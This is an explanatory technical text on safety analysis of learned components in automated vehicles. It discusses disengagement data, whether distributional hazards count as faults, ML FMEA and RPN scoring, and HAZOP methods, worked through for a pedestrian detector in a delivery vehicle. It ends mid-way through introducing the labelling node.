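Companies that test automated cars on California's roads must report every disengagement, which is when the system switches itself off or the safety driver takes over. Fu, Seemann and colleagues classified the causes of more than 2,500 disengagements from the state's 2021 reports in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They found that functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. Hanselaar and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on that study, give the shares as 69% for insufficiencies and 14% for faults.

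Fu and colleagues counted a disengagement as a fault if the company's report clearly stated that a software, hardware or other systematic fault had occurred, and as "out of scope" if the system had correctly switched itself off without any hazardous situation. They could analyse over 90% of the reports but found many of them ambiguous, because companies differ in how much detail they provide.

The rule for faults probably makes insufficiencies look more common than they are. If a software bug made a car swerve, but the company didn't know this or didn't mention it, the report would describe only the bad manoeuvre. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly warns that a badly planned route may come from the planning software or from inaccurate sensor data, and that the state's reports don't show which. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*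 (2024) adds that the number of disengagements for each cause varies with the method of analysis and the period. The five-to-one ratio is therefore good evidence that companies seldom reported a malfunction, but weaker evidence that the other cases involved none.

Fu and colleagues also watched 32 public videos of road tests, just over ten hours in total, with cars from nine brands. They compared the street with the picture of it on the car's display. They recorded 71 scenes with a wrong output, such as a missing traffic light, and judged that 62 of these could have become dangerous if the driver had not intervened or other people had behaved differently. None of the cars showed any sign of an internal fault in these scenes. People may be more likely to publish videos in which something goes wrong, so the count can't be used to estimate how often wrong outputs occur.

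In a third step, they ran three driving programs through identical simulated traffic and found 42 wrong outputs, including 23 missed objects. The most capable program, Baidu's Apollo, detected one cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while a simpler program did so earlier. This supports combining systems of different design, as Avizienis and colleagues recommend for development faults. But as Hanselaar and colleagues point out, when two systems disagree, neither can determine which is wrong.

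### Whether a distributional hazard is a fault

Many of the insufficiencies in the Californian reports would count as faults under the definitions of Avizienis and colleagues. They expect a dependability specification to identify the environment in which a system will operate, and they call an omission from this description a fault. For a vehicle that meets low sun on wet roads, the fault lies in the specification if it left out those conditions, or arose in development if the specification included them but the developers collected no such photographs.

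Their scheme also covers weather, as an external natural fault. Such faults, which include radiation, can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one through, such as a lack of shielding. Glare doesn't fit this category exactly, because they treat natural faults as physical faults of hardware and the vehicle's camera is working properly. Still, they probably would not have welcomed a separate term. In 2004 they complained of the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts" for familiar threats. Researchers who use ISO 21448 don't always distinguish faults from insufficiencies either. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, for example, write of "safety faults" that stem from insufficiencies.

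The alternative is to treat a distributional hazard as a relation between the model and the world. The detector in the glare example is acceptable in one town and unacceptable on the coast, even though the vehicles in both places have identical parts and weights. Retraining on photographs of glare may solve that problem, but the detector will still handle some other inputs badly, because no set of photographs covers everything. In this view, calling the hazard a "fault" wrongly suggests that repairing a part could remove it.

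A hazard that depends on the environment can still be a fault. The 787's counter was harmless in any aircraft that mechanics switched off every week, yet people still call it a fault. Engineers could calculate the 248 days from the size of the counter, and new software removed the problem for good. In contrast, nobody can calculate from the detector's weights which conditions it will mishandle, and no single correction will deal with all of them. This difference is a good reason not to call the general possibility of distribution shift a fault, but it doesn't excuse a particular hazard that the developers could have found.

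Counting every omitted condition as a fault would exclude very little, because omitted conditions, like omitted checks, are easy to name after an accident.

It seems more useful to judge each hazard by what the developers assumed, the set A in Burton's condition. If they promised that the detector would work in wet glare and it misses more people there than they allowed, there is a development fault. If they never mentioned glare, but a competent team would have expected a delivery vehicle to meet rain and sun, the specification is faulty. Cases where the world has changed are harder to judge. Two years after the release, for example, a new kind of electric scooter may appear whose riders the detector overlooks. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* recognises that assumptions about the environment can become invalid over time. The specification was not faulty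 when the company released the vehicle, but it becomes faulty if the company learns of the scooters and leaves its assumptions unchanged.

### What the choice of word changes

The word matters because companies assign work by it.

| | If they call it a fault | If they call it a relation between model and world |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | whoever supplied the faulty requirement, data or model | also the vehicle's maker and operator, who decide where it drives |
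| What they change | the requirement, the photographs or the weights | also the permitted conditions, the speed or the sensors |
| When the work is done | when the corrected version passes its tests | when the remaining risk is acceptable, and only while monitoring confirms it |

If the coastal operator of the delivery vehicles reports the glare as a fault, the detector's supplier will probably collect photographs and retrain the detector, which may take months. If the operator treats the glare as a mismatch between the detector and the coast, it can keep the vehicles off the road in low sun from tomorrow. The companies can do both, but one that looks only for a faulty part may overlook the quicker response, and a supplier that attributes the problem to conditions on the coast may never improve the detector.

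Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector suggests that developers have few options for dealing with some causes of error. For false alarms caused by distribution shift, he lists no design-time measures. His only countermeasure is software that detects, during operation, when an input is unlike the training data.

Restricting a vehicle to the conditions it was designed for, which Koopman and Widen call its operational design domain, requires it to detect when it has left them. They consider this more challenging than stopping safely, since a learned model may not detect an unfamiliar feature at all. Stopping whenever the system is uncertain also has risks. By their account, San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, in some cases because a vehicle had immobilised itself to avoid a crash.

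The two views differ most over when the work is finished. Koopman and Widen write that carmakers presume a vehicle to be safe once series production begins, and attribute any later safety defect to defective development or manufacturing. ISO 21448 has a chapter on monitoring vehicles in operation, but its users still have to reach an acceptable level of risk before the first release. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 adds a periodic review of the whole safety argument, as well as retraining and renewed approval where data from the road require it. For the detector, this would mean checking every season whether the amount of glare the vehicles meet is still below the 2.6% at which the miss rate exceeds the limit.

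A regulator can sometimes act without settling what counts as a fault. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA treats a specific behaviour, a design defect or another issue as a safety defect if the agency can connect it with a pattern of harmful events. They cite the 2023 recall of Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot, which followed an investigation of at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles. The recall concerned a pattern of crashes rather than one reproducible defect. In those crashes, the system had operated outside its intended conditions and had not done enough to keep drivers attentive.

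## Carrying out an FMEA on a machine-learning pipeline

A team can carry out an FMEA on the delivery vehicle's camera cable but not on the layers of the detector's network, which have no stated functions of their own. The steps that produced the network do have functions. Labellers should draw a box around every pedestrian, for example, and the training run should find weights that also work on new photographs. An analyst can ask how each step might fail and how that failure would affect the finished model.

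Factories have long used process FMEA, a version of the method that examines the steps of production instead of the parts of the product. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc, adapted it to machine learning in *Introducing the ML FMEA*. In a public presentation, transcribed in Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), they explain the method's premise that a good process should produce a good model.

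This approach helps when something has already gone wrong. One presenter said that analysts who trace a hazard to a model may simply recommend better training data. If the photographs are fine but the labellers made the same mistake throughout, collecting more photographs would only produce more wrong labels.

A good process does not guarantee a good model, because the same training recipe can produce detectors that perform very differently in wet glare. A process FMEA can reduce the number of ways a model can turn out badly, but developers still have to test the model itself.

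### The steps of ML FMEA

Schmitt and colleagues divide development into eleven steps and list several possible failures and mitigations for each. The table shows one failure and its mitigation for each step. The failure modes and mitigations are theirs, but the causes are invented examples for the pedestrian detector.

| Step | Failure mode | Possible cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | the request is incomplete | nobody asks for photographs of wheelchair users | a clear definition of the problem |
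| 2. Collect data | the data are insufficient | the camera cars drive only in dry weather | varied sampling that includes rare events |
| 3. Ingest data | messages go missing during transmission | the network connection drops out | buffering and sending lost data again |
| 4. Validate data | anomalies go unnoticed | nobody checks the files after a disk defect | automatic checks for outliers, gaps and duplicates |
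| 5. Preprocess data | poor handling of missing values | each engineer fills the gaps differently | a standard cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | the model memorises its examples | most photographs show the same few streets | cross-validation, which holds back a different part of the data each time |
| 7. Tune model | the settings are poor | the developers try only three learning rates | a systematic search for settings |
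| 8. Analyse model | the team relies on a single metric | the report contains only the overall miss rate | several metrics and a study of the errors |
| 9. Deploy model | the hardware is inadequate | the vehicle's computer has too little memory | an automatic check before release |
| 10. Validate model | the test is unrepresentative | the test photographs come from the training streets | tests under real conditions |
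| 11. Analyse feedback | performance declines unnoticed | nobody compares new pictures with the training data | monitoring for drift |

Deploying here means moving the model from the developers' servers to the vehicle's computer. The team still has to validate it there before any vehicle uses it on the road.

Schmitt and colleagues also published a free template with failure modes, causes and mitigations already filled in. Most of its columns match those of an ordinary process FMEA, including the three scores, the RPN and an owner for each row. The team uses a column of guide words to help think of causes. For "insufficient data preprocessing", the word "missing" suggests badly handled missing values, and "incorrect" suggests data on the wrong scale.

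Some of the mitigations don't fit the problems they are meant to solve. For a wrong choice of algorithm, the paper recommends an automated search for better settings, which would only improve the settings of the wrong algorithm. The presenters at the online event gave better advice, which was to clarify the problem and then compare two or three kinds of model on the same data. For delays in importing data, the paper recommends checking the data's accuracy and completeness, which would not make the import any faster. A team that starts from the template should check whether each mitigation would prevent or reveal the failure beside it.

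The 2025 paper was conceptual, and its pipeline had no separate labelling step. Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) added one in *The ML FMEA in Action*, after applying the method to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. This new Step 5 covers constructing the reward or the "ground truth", meaning the answers that the model should learn. The 2026 paper also added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. Torc's presenters had already warned that an ML FMEA without a hazard analysis would be problematic.

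The follow-up also introduces new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous for machine-learning development. It links the method's documents to the requirements of five standards and technical reports, including ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The paper calls the method proven. Developers can show that a method is workable by applying it themselves, but a comparison with teams that don't use it would be better evidence that it prevents faults.

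### Starting from the standard, the clinic or the output

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) includes process FMEA among its methods for "offline training", which ends before the system goes into use. A model that keeps learning on the road may change after the analysis, and Schmitt and colleagues advise against such learning. TR 5469 devotes about one of its 73 pages to the subject, and Schmitt and colleagues complain that it gives little guidance. A company can cite it to justify a process FMEA but will need something like ML FMEA for the details.

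A hospital that buys a finished model can analyse how its staff use the model, even though it usually can't examine how the developers trained it. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, treat the model as one step of a clinical workflow. In their example, a scanner produces images, a model marks possible tumours, and physicians interpret the results and decide on the treatment. The team maps this process, carries out an FMEA, draws a fault tree and then designs quality checks. The table shows some of the scores from their FMEA.

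| Step | Cause of failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | hardware failure | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model's prediction | improper input | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Model's prediction | non-robust model | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| Interpretation | human error | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Interpretation | faulty output from the model | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |

Mercolli and colleagues warn readers not to reuse these scores in a real FMEA. They conservatively assumed that the model is not robust, meaning that small changes in an image could make it fail, and that nobody would notice the failure. In their fault tree, a wrong prescription requires both a faulty output and physicians who overlook the mistake. If the physicians' review is reliable, the team can lower the detection score in a second round. Lowering it from 10 to 2, for instance, would reduce the RPN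 from 240 to 48 without any change to the model.

A clinic can then use an unreliable model safely, but only if the physicians really examine the images themselves. Mercolli and colleagues don't want a clinic to depend on this barrier alone, so they also recommend regularly testing the model on the clinic's own data, including corrupted images.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from the model's outputs instead and classify the ways in which an output can contribute to a hazard. They call an output accurate if it is close enough to the true or best possible value. They call performance expected if it matches what the developers observed during validation, for inputs that the requirements cover. Combining these two distinctions gives four modes.

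| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | a car correctly locates old lane markings that no longer apply, and follows them |
| Expected with error | on an ordinary road, sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is |
| Unexpected and accurate | a drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by banking left, which earns the highest reward, but the rules require both aircraft to bank right |
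| Unexpected with error | a detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

An output can also meet its requirement and still be dangerous, because Smith and colleagues set the safety limit separately. Suppose a lane-keeping system's requirement allows it to misjudge the distance to the lane edge by up to 20 centimetres, but the car may leave its lane if the error exceeds 15. An error of 17 centimetres meets the requirement but is unsafe, and an FMEA team that looks only for broken requirements would miss it.

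Smith and colleagues recommend using their modes alongside an FMEA. For the delivery vehicle, one analyst could start from a missing box for a woman in dark clothes and work back to the training data. Another could start from the labelling and work forward to the vehicle's behaviour. If the two accounts don't connect, one of them is probably missing something. The modes have no scores, so they can help a team find hazards but not rank them.

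### A worked row for the detector

A typical row covers the labelling of pedestrians. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a missing box, a badly placed box or a wrong label can each worsen an object detector's performance. The entries and numbers below are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | construct the ground truth |
| Function | mark every pedestrian correctly |
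| Failure mode | some pedestrians have no box or the wrong label |
| Effect on the model | the detector learns to treat similar people as background |
| Effect on the vehicle | it doesn't brake for somebody on the road |
| Cause | one person labels each photograph and overlooks people in shadow |
| Existing control | a supervisor looks through some of the photographs |
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 9 × 4 × 6 = 216 |
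| Action | two people label each photograph, and auditors recheck a sample |
| Expected scores after the action | 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 |

The severity score should come from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. Torc's presenters likewise say that severity scores pass down from the system's FMEA. On this team's scale, 10 means a probable death and 9 a serious injury. The vehicle travels at only 5 metres per second, so crash statistics might support a 9, but choosing between the two scores takes some guesswork. The score stays at 9 after the action because better labels don't make a collision less harmful.

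To score occurrence, the team first has to decide what to count. If it counts data sets, the score should be 10, because practically every large data set contains some mislabelled pedestrians. If it counts pedestrians, it can have specialists recheck a sample. Suppose they find 16 mistakes among 2,000 pedestrians, a rate of 0.8%, and rates between 0.5% and 1% score 4 on the team's scale. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.46% to 1.3%, so a 3 or a 5 would also be defensible. The RPN could therefore range from 162 to 270.

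The new occurrence score of 2, which stands for 0.1% to 0.2%, is a prediction. If the two labellers made mistakes independently, both would miss the same person only 0.8% · 0.8% ≈ 0.006% of the time. But some people are hard for anybody to see. Suppose that 2% of pedestrians are hard to see, and that each labeller misses 30% of these and 0.2% of the others. Each labeller still misses about 0.8% overall, but the share that both miss is

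0.02 · 0.3² + 0.98 · 0.002² ≈ 0.18%.

This would justify a score of 2, provided the team keeps every correct box that either labeller draws. Duplication helps much less when the copies share a weakness, as with the 787's four control units.

The detection score of 6 is mostly a guess, because nobody knows how many mistakes the supervisor overlooked. Testing the finished detector may not reveal them either. If the same people labelled the test photographs, they probably overlooked similar pedestrians there, and the test won't count an error when the detector misses those pedestrians. The team could measure how well the supervisor catches missing boxes by secretly deleting some and counting how many deletions the supervisor finds.

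The expected score of 3 is a guess too, and it depends on how the auditors choose their sample. If 2% of the pedestrians use wheelchairs and a fifth of these have no box, a random audit of 200 pedestrians has a 45% chance of finding none of the missing boxes. The auditors would do better to include extra photographs of wheelchair users. The figure of 54 is only a target until somebody measures the new labels and tests the audit.

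### What the product hides

The scores only rank failures, so the fall from 216 to 54 doesn't establish a fourfold reduction in risk. A failure with an occurrence score of 4, for example, isn't necessarily twice as frequent as one with a score of 2.

The scales in the hospital example show how large the distortion can be. An occurrence score of 1 means a failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and a 10 means more than 5%. A detection score of 1 means fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures escape notice, and a 10 means more than 1 in 5. The chance that a failure both happens and escapes notice is therefore over a million times greater at the top of the scales than at the bottom (0.05 · 0.2 compared with 0.0001 · 0.0001), but the product of the two scores is only 100 times greater.

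Very different risks can also receive the same RPN. A severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 3 give an RPN of 60, and so do scores of 3, 4 and 5. The first set could describe a rare fault that kills a pedestrian, and the second a more common fault that delays a parcel. Of the 1,000 possible combinations, 24 give 60. A less severe failure can even receive a higher RPN. In the hospital example, the non-robust model has a severity of 8 and an RPN of 240, while human error has a severity of 10 and an RPN of 120. Mercolli and colleagues themselves question whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful.

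The usual reply is to rank by severity first. The 2019 handbook from the car-industry associations AIAG and VDA takes this approach. Its lookup table assigns each combination of severity, occurrence and detection a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity and least on detection. A strict ranking by severity would always put the possible death ahead of the late parcel, but the handbook's table can give even a very severe failure a low priority if it is unlikely enough.

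Changing the formula solves only part of the problem for the detector. Almost any failure in the pipeline, from a missing photograph to a bad learning rate, could lead to the vehicle hitting somebody, so most rows will have a severity of 9 or 10. Their order then depends on the occurrence and detection ratings, for which the team has the least evidence. Measuring occurrence and detection would probably improve the ranking more than a new formula would.

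### What practitioners thought of the method

An FMEA takes time and cooperation between teams, which companies may be unwilling to provide. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, such as the risk that a chatbot responds unfavourably about poorer neighbourhoods. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. The participants then discussed how they would apply the methods to systems they had assessed.

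In STPA, analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask when taking an action, omitting it or mistiming it would be unsafe. Participants liked that the method includes the people affected and other automated systems. They also liked the ordered steps of FMEA, which a few compared with exercises they already did. Both methods offered a structure that participants' own work lacked, since they had no common definition of a social or ethical risk and often adapted their existing methods to each project.

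Some participants suggested dividing an FMEA by the uses of a product or by the steps of development, as ML FMEA later did. They thought the model itself would be hard to divide, because its functions are spread across the network.

Many of the obstacles they described had little to do with either method. Companies reward product teams for launches, which a risk assessment can delay. Responsibility for a data set was not always clear, and the people who found a risk often could not make anyone fix it. One product manager thought that companies would have to change their incentives and hire an entirely new type of person.

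Participants also had doubts about the methods. FMEA has no step for examining how people interact with a system, and participants wanted it to specify whose losses to count, whether the company's, the users' or society's. One researcher could not say whether some future harms were 10% or 90% likely, which makes an occurrence score nearly meaningless. STPA would require more training and more coordination between teams. An ethicist warned that its diagrams replace social phenomena with inadequate proxies. Some participants questioned how either method would work for a system with no defined use, such as a large language model.

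The interviews are better evidence about the companies than about the methods. Participants knew the organisational problems from their daily work, but they had no expertise in safety engineering and spent only about ten minutes discussing each method. Rismani and colleagues also point out that neither method can show whether a technology is good for society. An FMEA might make a system that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but it would not address the objection that nobody should automate this task.

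### Signs of a poor FMEA

A reviewer can often spot a poor FMEA from a few rows, for example when it mixes failures of the model with failures of the process that made it. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, noticed this in a published list of machine-learning failures, where some entries were potential causes of others. "The detector misses people in shadow" and "labellers overlook people in shadow" may describe the same chain of events, in which case giving each its own row would count one risk twice. The ML FMEA paper is not entirely clear on this distinction either, because it matches its causes column to the effects column of an ordinary process FMEA.

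The reviewer should also ask where the scores came from. Many RPNs just below the limit for action are suspicious, as are improved scores that the team entered before making the improvements. The detection scale may also be reversed. Rismani and colleagues describe a scale on which a high score means that detection is likely, but they still treat a high RPN as a high risk. On that scale, a better audit in the row for mislabelled pedestrians would raise the detection score from 5 to 8 and, with the other scores unchanged, the RPN from 180 to 288.

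An unchanged template is another bad sign. Torc's presenters expect every company to have its own pipeline, so a generic table probably won't describe any of them well. Language models make it easier to produce such tables. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* describes a method for drafting a complete FMEA, including the scores, from diagrams of car systems. The drafts were 92% accurate at identifying signals and categorising components, measured against expert-validated answers. This could save engineers a lot of work, but a diagram of the delivery vehicle doesn't show how often its labellers overlook people.

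Even a careful FMEA table can mislead if people claim too much for it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* criticises attempts to apply FMEA and similar methods to AI that misunderstand the methods' scope and what their results mean. Torc's presenters say that ML FMEA should be one part of a larger safety case, not a stand-alone safety tool. Reliamag lists failures caused by interactions as one of the method's gaps. For example, slightly late braking and slightly inaccurate distances may each look harmless in their own rows, but together they could cause a collision.

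The date of the last change can also show that the table is out of date. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), a standard for all kinds of products and processes, describes the method as a "living process" that should lead to better designs and not just completed forms. If the delivery company moves its vehicles to a rainy coast, a table last changed before the move still describes the risks of the old town, so the team should reconsider at least the rows on data collection, testing and monitoring.

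## Carrying out a HAZOP on a learned component

A pipeline FMEA covers the steps that produce a detector. A team can use a HAZOP to examine how the finished detector might depart from what the vehicle needs, but the method only works on nodes with a stated intent. The team can state an intent for the detector as a whole, such as "return a box for every pedestrian", because other parts of the vehicle rely on its output. It can't state one for a layer inside the detector's network, so the guide words "more" and "less" have no baseline there.

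Deciding what to apply the guide words to is harder than extending the standard list. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) concludes that HAZOP seems unsuitable for vehicles unless it is modified, because the standard has no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. But a team can add words if its members agree on what each one means.

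### A HAZOP on three levels

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method for dividing a system into three levels and carrying out a HAZOP on each. The case study is an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock. A network called YOLO detects and locates objects in the camera's images, and the vehicle uses the results to plan its path.

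1. At the system level, the nodes are the blocks of an ordinary workflow diagram, such as the hardware or the transmission of data. For the flow from the camera to the network, the deviation "no action" leads to an erratic trajectory, because the current pushes a passive vehicle off course. One cause is a temporary loss of sensor data. The suggested protections include acoustic guidance and a greater distance from obstacles when the vehicle is uncertain.
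2. At the lifecycle level, the nodes are steps of development, such as collecting data, labelling, choosing settings and deploying the model. "Wrong label" leads to low accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard, since it can't cause an accident without passing through the vehicle's hardware.
3. At the inner level, the nodes are parts of the network. In a network of up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger one, the analysts group the layers into blocks by function. For YOLO they used "feature extracting" and "object detection".
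4. The analysts then link the causes, hazards and protections they have found, within and across the levels.

Qi and colleagues keep familiar guide words such as "no", redefine three others and add five. The examples below are invented.

| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Part of (redefined) | incomplete structure, definition or setting | the definition of a pedestrian omits wheelchair users |
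| Less (redefined) | a smaller amount of data | there are few photographs from winter |
| More (redefined) | a large amount of data | thousands of pictures show the same street |
| Wrong (new) | wrong setting or value | a dog has the label "person" |
| Invalid (new) | invalid value or flow, possibly in conflict with other components | the boxes refer to a picture of another size |
| Incomplete (new) | incomplete value | a box has a position but no height |
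| Perturbed (new) | an outside attacker has changed the data | somebody has slipped altered photographs into the collection |
| Incapable (new) | nobody can label part of the data | a blurred shape may or may not be a person |

Analysts link the levels mainly by looking for matching guide words. If they have found "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level, they should check whether one causes the other. They should also compare words where one meaning includes the other, such as "no" and "part of", and words with similar meanings. Qi and colleagues admit that experts may choose different words for the same cause, so the rule works only in the ideal case of identical words. The overlap between "part of" and "incomplete" in their list makes such mismatches likely.

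Qi and colleagues also propose a Bayesian network. In this diagram, arrows connect causes, threats and protections, and each node has a table giving its probability for every state of the nodes that point to it. In principle, analysts could use the network to calculate how much a better check on the data would reduce the chance of a successful attack, but experts would have to supply the structure and the probabilities. The numbers in the published fragment are only illustrative, and Qi and colleagues call using such networks in practice an open challenge.

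They judge that HILLS is promising and that it also shows how difficult such systems are to analyse. Their case study shows that a team can fill in the tables at all three levels, but they did not compare the results with those of an ordinary HAZOP. They also suggest that a hazard found at several nodes may occur more often and deserve priority. This is doubtful, because the number of nodes where a hazard is found depends partly on how finely the analysts divided the system.

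The lifecycle level seems the most useful addition, since people can write down what labelling and data collection are meant to achieve. The inner level is less convincing. "Feature extracting" describes what the analysts think a block of layers does, and nobody has specified which features it should extract. The causes listed for "wrong extracting" include an unsuitable kernel size (the size of the image patch that a layer processes at once) and a learning rate that is too high. Developers choose both before training, so the analysis leads back to the lifecycle level. Qi and colleagues allow analysts to skip the inner level if they can find and deal with all the hazards at the other two.

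### From a HAZOP to a reliability target

Another way to handle the missing intents is to treat the whole network as one component and work out how reliable it has to be. Dong, Huang and colleagues do this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022) for an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. Three of them also worked on HILLS.

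The team begins with properties that the mission must have, such as keeping a safe distance from the equipment, and uses a HAZOP to find how the vehicle might violate them. For example, a misclassification may cause a "wrong value" on the flow from the detector to the path planner, which may lead to a collision. The team repeats the HAZOP after adding a protection, because the protection may create a new safety property. It then writes each hazard as a chain of events from cause to consequence and joins the chains into a fault tree. It sets a tolerable probability for the event at the top of the tree and works down to the probability it can allow for each basic event, including a misclassification.

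The delivery vehicle offers a simple example. Suppose that the company will tolerate a failure to brake in one of every million encounters with a pedestrian, and that both the detector and the radar must miss the person for this to happen. If the radar misses 1 person in 1,000, independently of the detector, the detector may also miss 1 in 1,000. But suppose that half of each sensor's misses occur in heavy rain, which affects 1% of encounters. Each sensor then misses 5% of people in the rain, and the chance that both miss somebody is about

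0.01 · 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.000025,

or 25 times the limit. The fault tree gives a sound target only if the team has found such common causes.

To check the network against its target, Dong and colleagues estimate the probability that it misclassifies a random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx.

Here I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) describes how likely the vehicle is to meet x in use. Op(x) is estimated from collected data, and the network is tested on small variations of known pictures.

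They suggest basing the target for the whole vehicle on how well human divers or remote operators do the same job, but warn that statistics on this may be lacking. Their measure also covers only classification. Their HAZOP includes the deviation "too late", but this has no target yet because they leave the timing of detections to future work.

Compared with HILLS, this approach produces a requirement that the network can be tested against. It is less helpful for deciding what to repair if the network fails the test, because the analysis stops at "misclassification" and doesn't continue to the labels or the settings.

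### Applying guide words to the scene

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to the world in front of the camera, rather than to the vision program, to find which difficult situations a set of test pictures should contain. They chose HAZOP over FMEA and fault trees because analysts can use it with little initial knowledge of a system, and because its guide words stimulate ideas.

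Their model follows information from the scene to the result. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches the camera, and a program processes the picture. A hazard is anything that causes information to be lost on the way. They divided this model into seven locations, including the medium, the camera's optics and its electronics, and described them with 52 parameters. They added ten guide words for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "spatial periodic", to the seven basic ones.

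| Parameter | Guide word | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of a light source | More | overexposed objects |
| Texture of an object | No | the program can't match points between two pictures |
| Positions of several objects | Spatial periodic | the program confuses similar objects in a regular row |
| Reflections between objects | Close | the program takes a mirrored scene for a real one |

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. Some combinations have several meanings and others have none, and the final list has 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on the list over the course of a year.

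Zendel and colleagues then tried the list on stereo vision, in which a program estimates distances from a pair of pictures. Six experts judged 289 entries relevant and looked for each of them in three popular data sets.

| Data set | Scenes | Picture pairs | Relevant hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | indoor | 26 | 34 (12%) |
| Middlebury 2014 | indoor | 23 | 57 (20%) |
| KITTI | roads | 194 | 76 (26%) |

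Even the best of the three data sets lacked almost three-quarters of the hazards. Most of the hazards present involved overexposure, underexposure, a lack of texture or objects hiding one another. All three lacked many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together. The percentages overstate how well the data sets cover the hazards, because a single example was enough for a hazard to count as present.

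To see whether the hazards mattered, the researchers ran six stereo programs on the pictures. Every program made more errors in the hazardous areas than in the pictures as a whole, by factors of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed patches of the same size were about as easy as the whole pictures, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference. The KITTI results are less reliable because more than half of the pixels had no correct answer to compare with.

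This is better evidence than most hazard lists have. However, the six programs followed hand-written rules, and a trained detector can have weaknesses unrelated to lost information. For example, it may miss a clearly visible woman in a wheelchair at noon because its training labels left out wheelchair users. The list would help the developers plan tests in glare, but they would need another source to decide which kinds of people to include.

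*Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) uses the checklist to plan new data sets, compare existing ones and find gaps. The checklist has grown to over 1,000 entries, according to the dissertation's abstract.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends applying the guide words "no", "less" and "wrong" to a data set's requirements and design, and gives missing pictures of pedestrians at night as an example. It also lists properties from ISO/PAS 8800, such as completeness and independence, which a team could use as HAZOP parameters. For instance, "no independence" would describe test pictures that come from the same video as the training pictures.

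### A short HAZOP of the pedestrian detector

A good node to start with for the delivery vehicle is the flow of boxes from the detector to the vehicle's control code. In this example, the detector also has a label for cyclists. The team writes the intent: "Within 100 milliseconds of each picture, the code receives one box labelled 'person' for each pedestrian up to 40 metres ahead, and no other boxes with that label." The table shows four of the deviations.

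| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | no box for a woman on the crossing | glare from a wet road | the vehicle doesn't brake | let the radar trigger the brakes too |
| More | a phantom, meaning a box where nobody is | a life-size figure on a poster | the vehicle brakes suddenly, and a cyclist behind may hit it | brake only if the box appears in five pictures in a row |
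| Other than | the label "cyclist" for a woman pushing her bicycle | most bicycles in the training pictures had riders | the code expects her to leave the path sooner than she does | predict from her measured speed, not her label |
| Late | the boxes arrive 300 milliseconds late | the computer overheats and slows down | braking starts later | put a time on each list, and slow down if it is old |

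Here, the guide word "no" can mean that the detector misses one person, returns an empty list, or returns nothing because it has crashed. If the braking code treats a missing list like an empty one, it will respond to a crashed detector as if the street were empty. The timestamp on each list would also solve this problem.

How much a delay matters depends on the vehicle's speed. In 300 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4.2 metres. The delivery vehicle, at 5 metres per second, travels only 1.5 metres, but this can still cause a collision. It normally needs about 4.1 metres to stop, so it would stop in time if somebody stepped out 5 metres ahead. With the delay, it would need 5.6 metres and would hit the person at about 2.2 metres per second.

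The action against phantoms also causes a delay. At 30 pictures a second, the fifth picture arrives 0.13 seconds after the first, which is already more than the intent allows. So after agreeing on this action, the team should apply "late" again, as Dong and colleagues repeat their HAZOP after adding a protection.

The next node is the set of training labels. Its intent is that labellers draw one box around the whole body of every pedestrian, including any part that a parked car hides, and draw no other boxes. Two guide words illustrate what the team may find.

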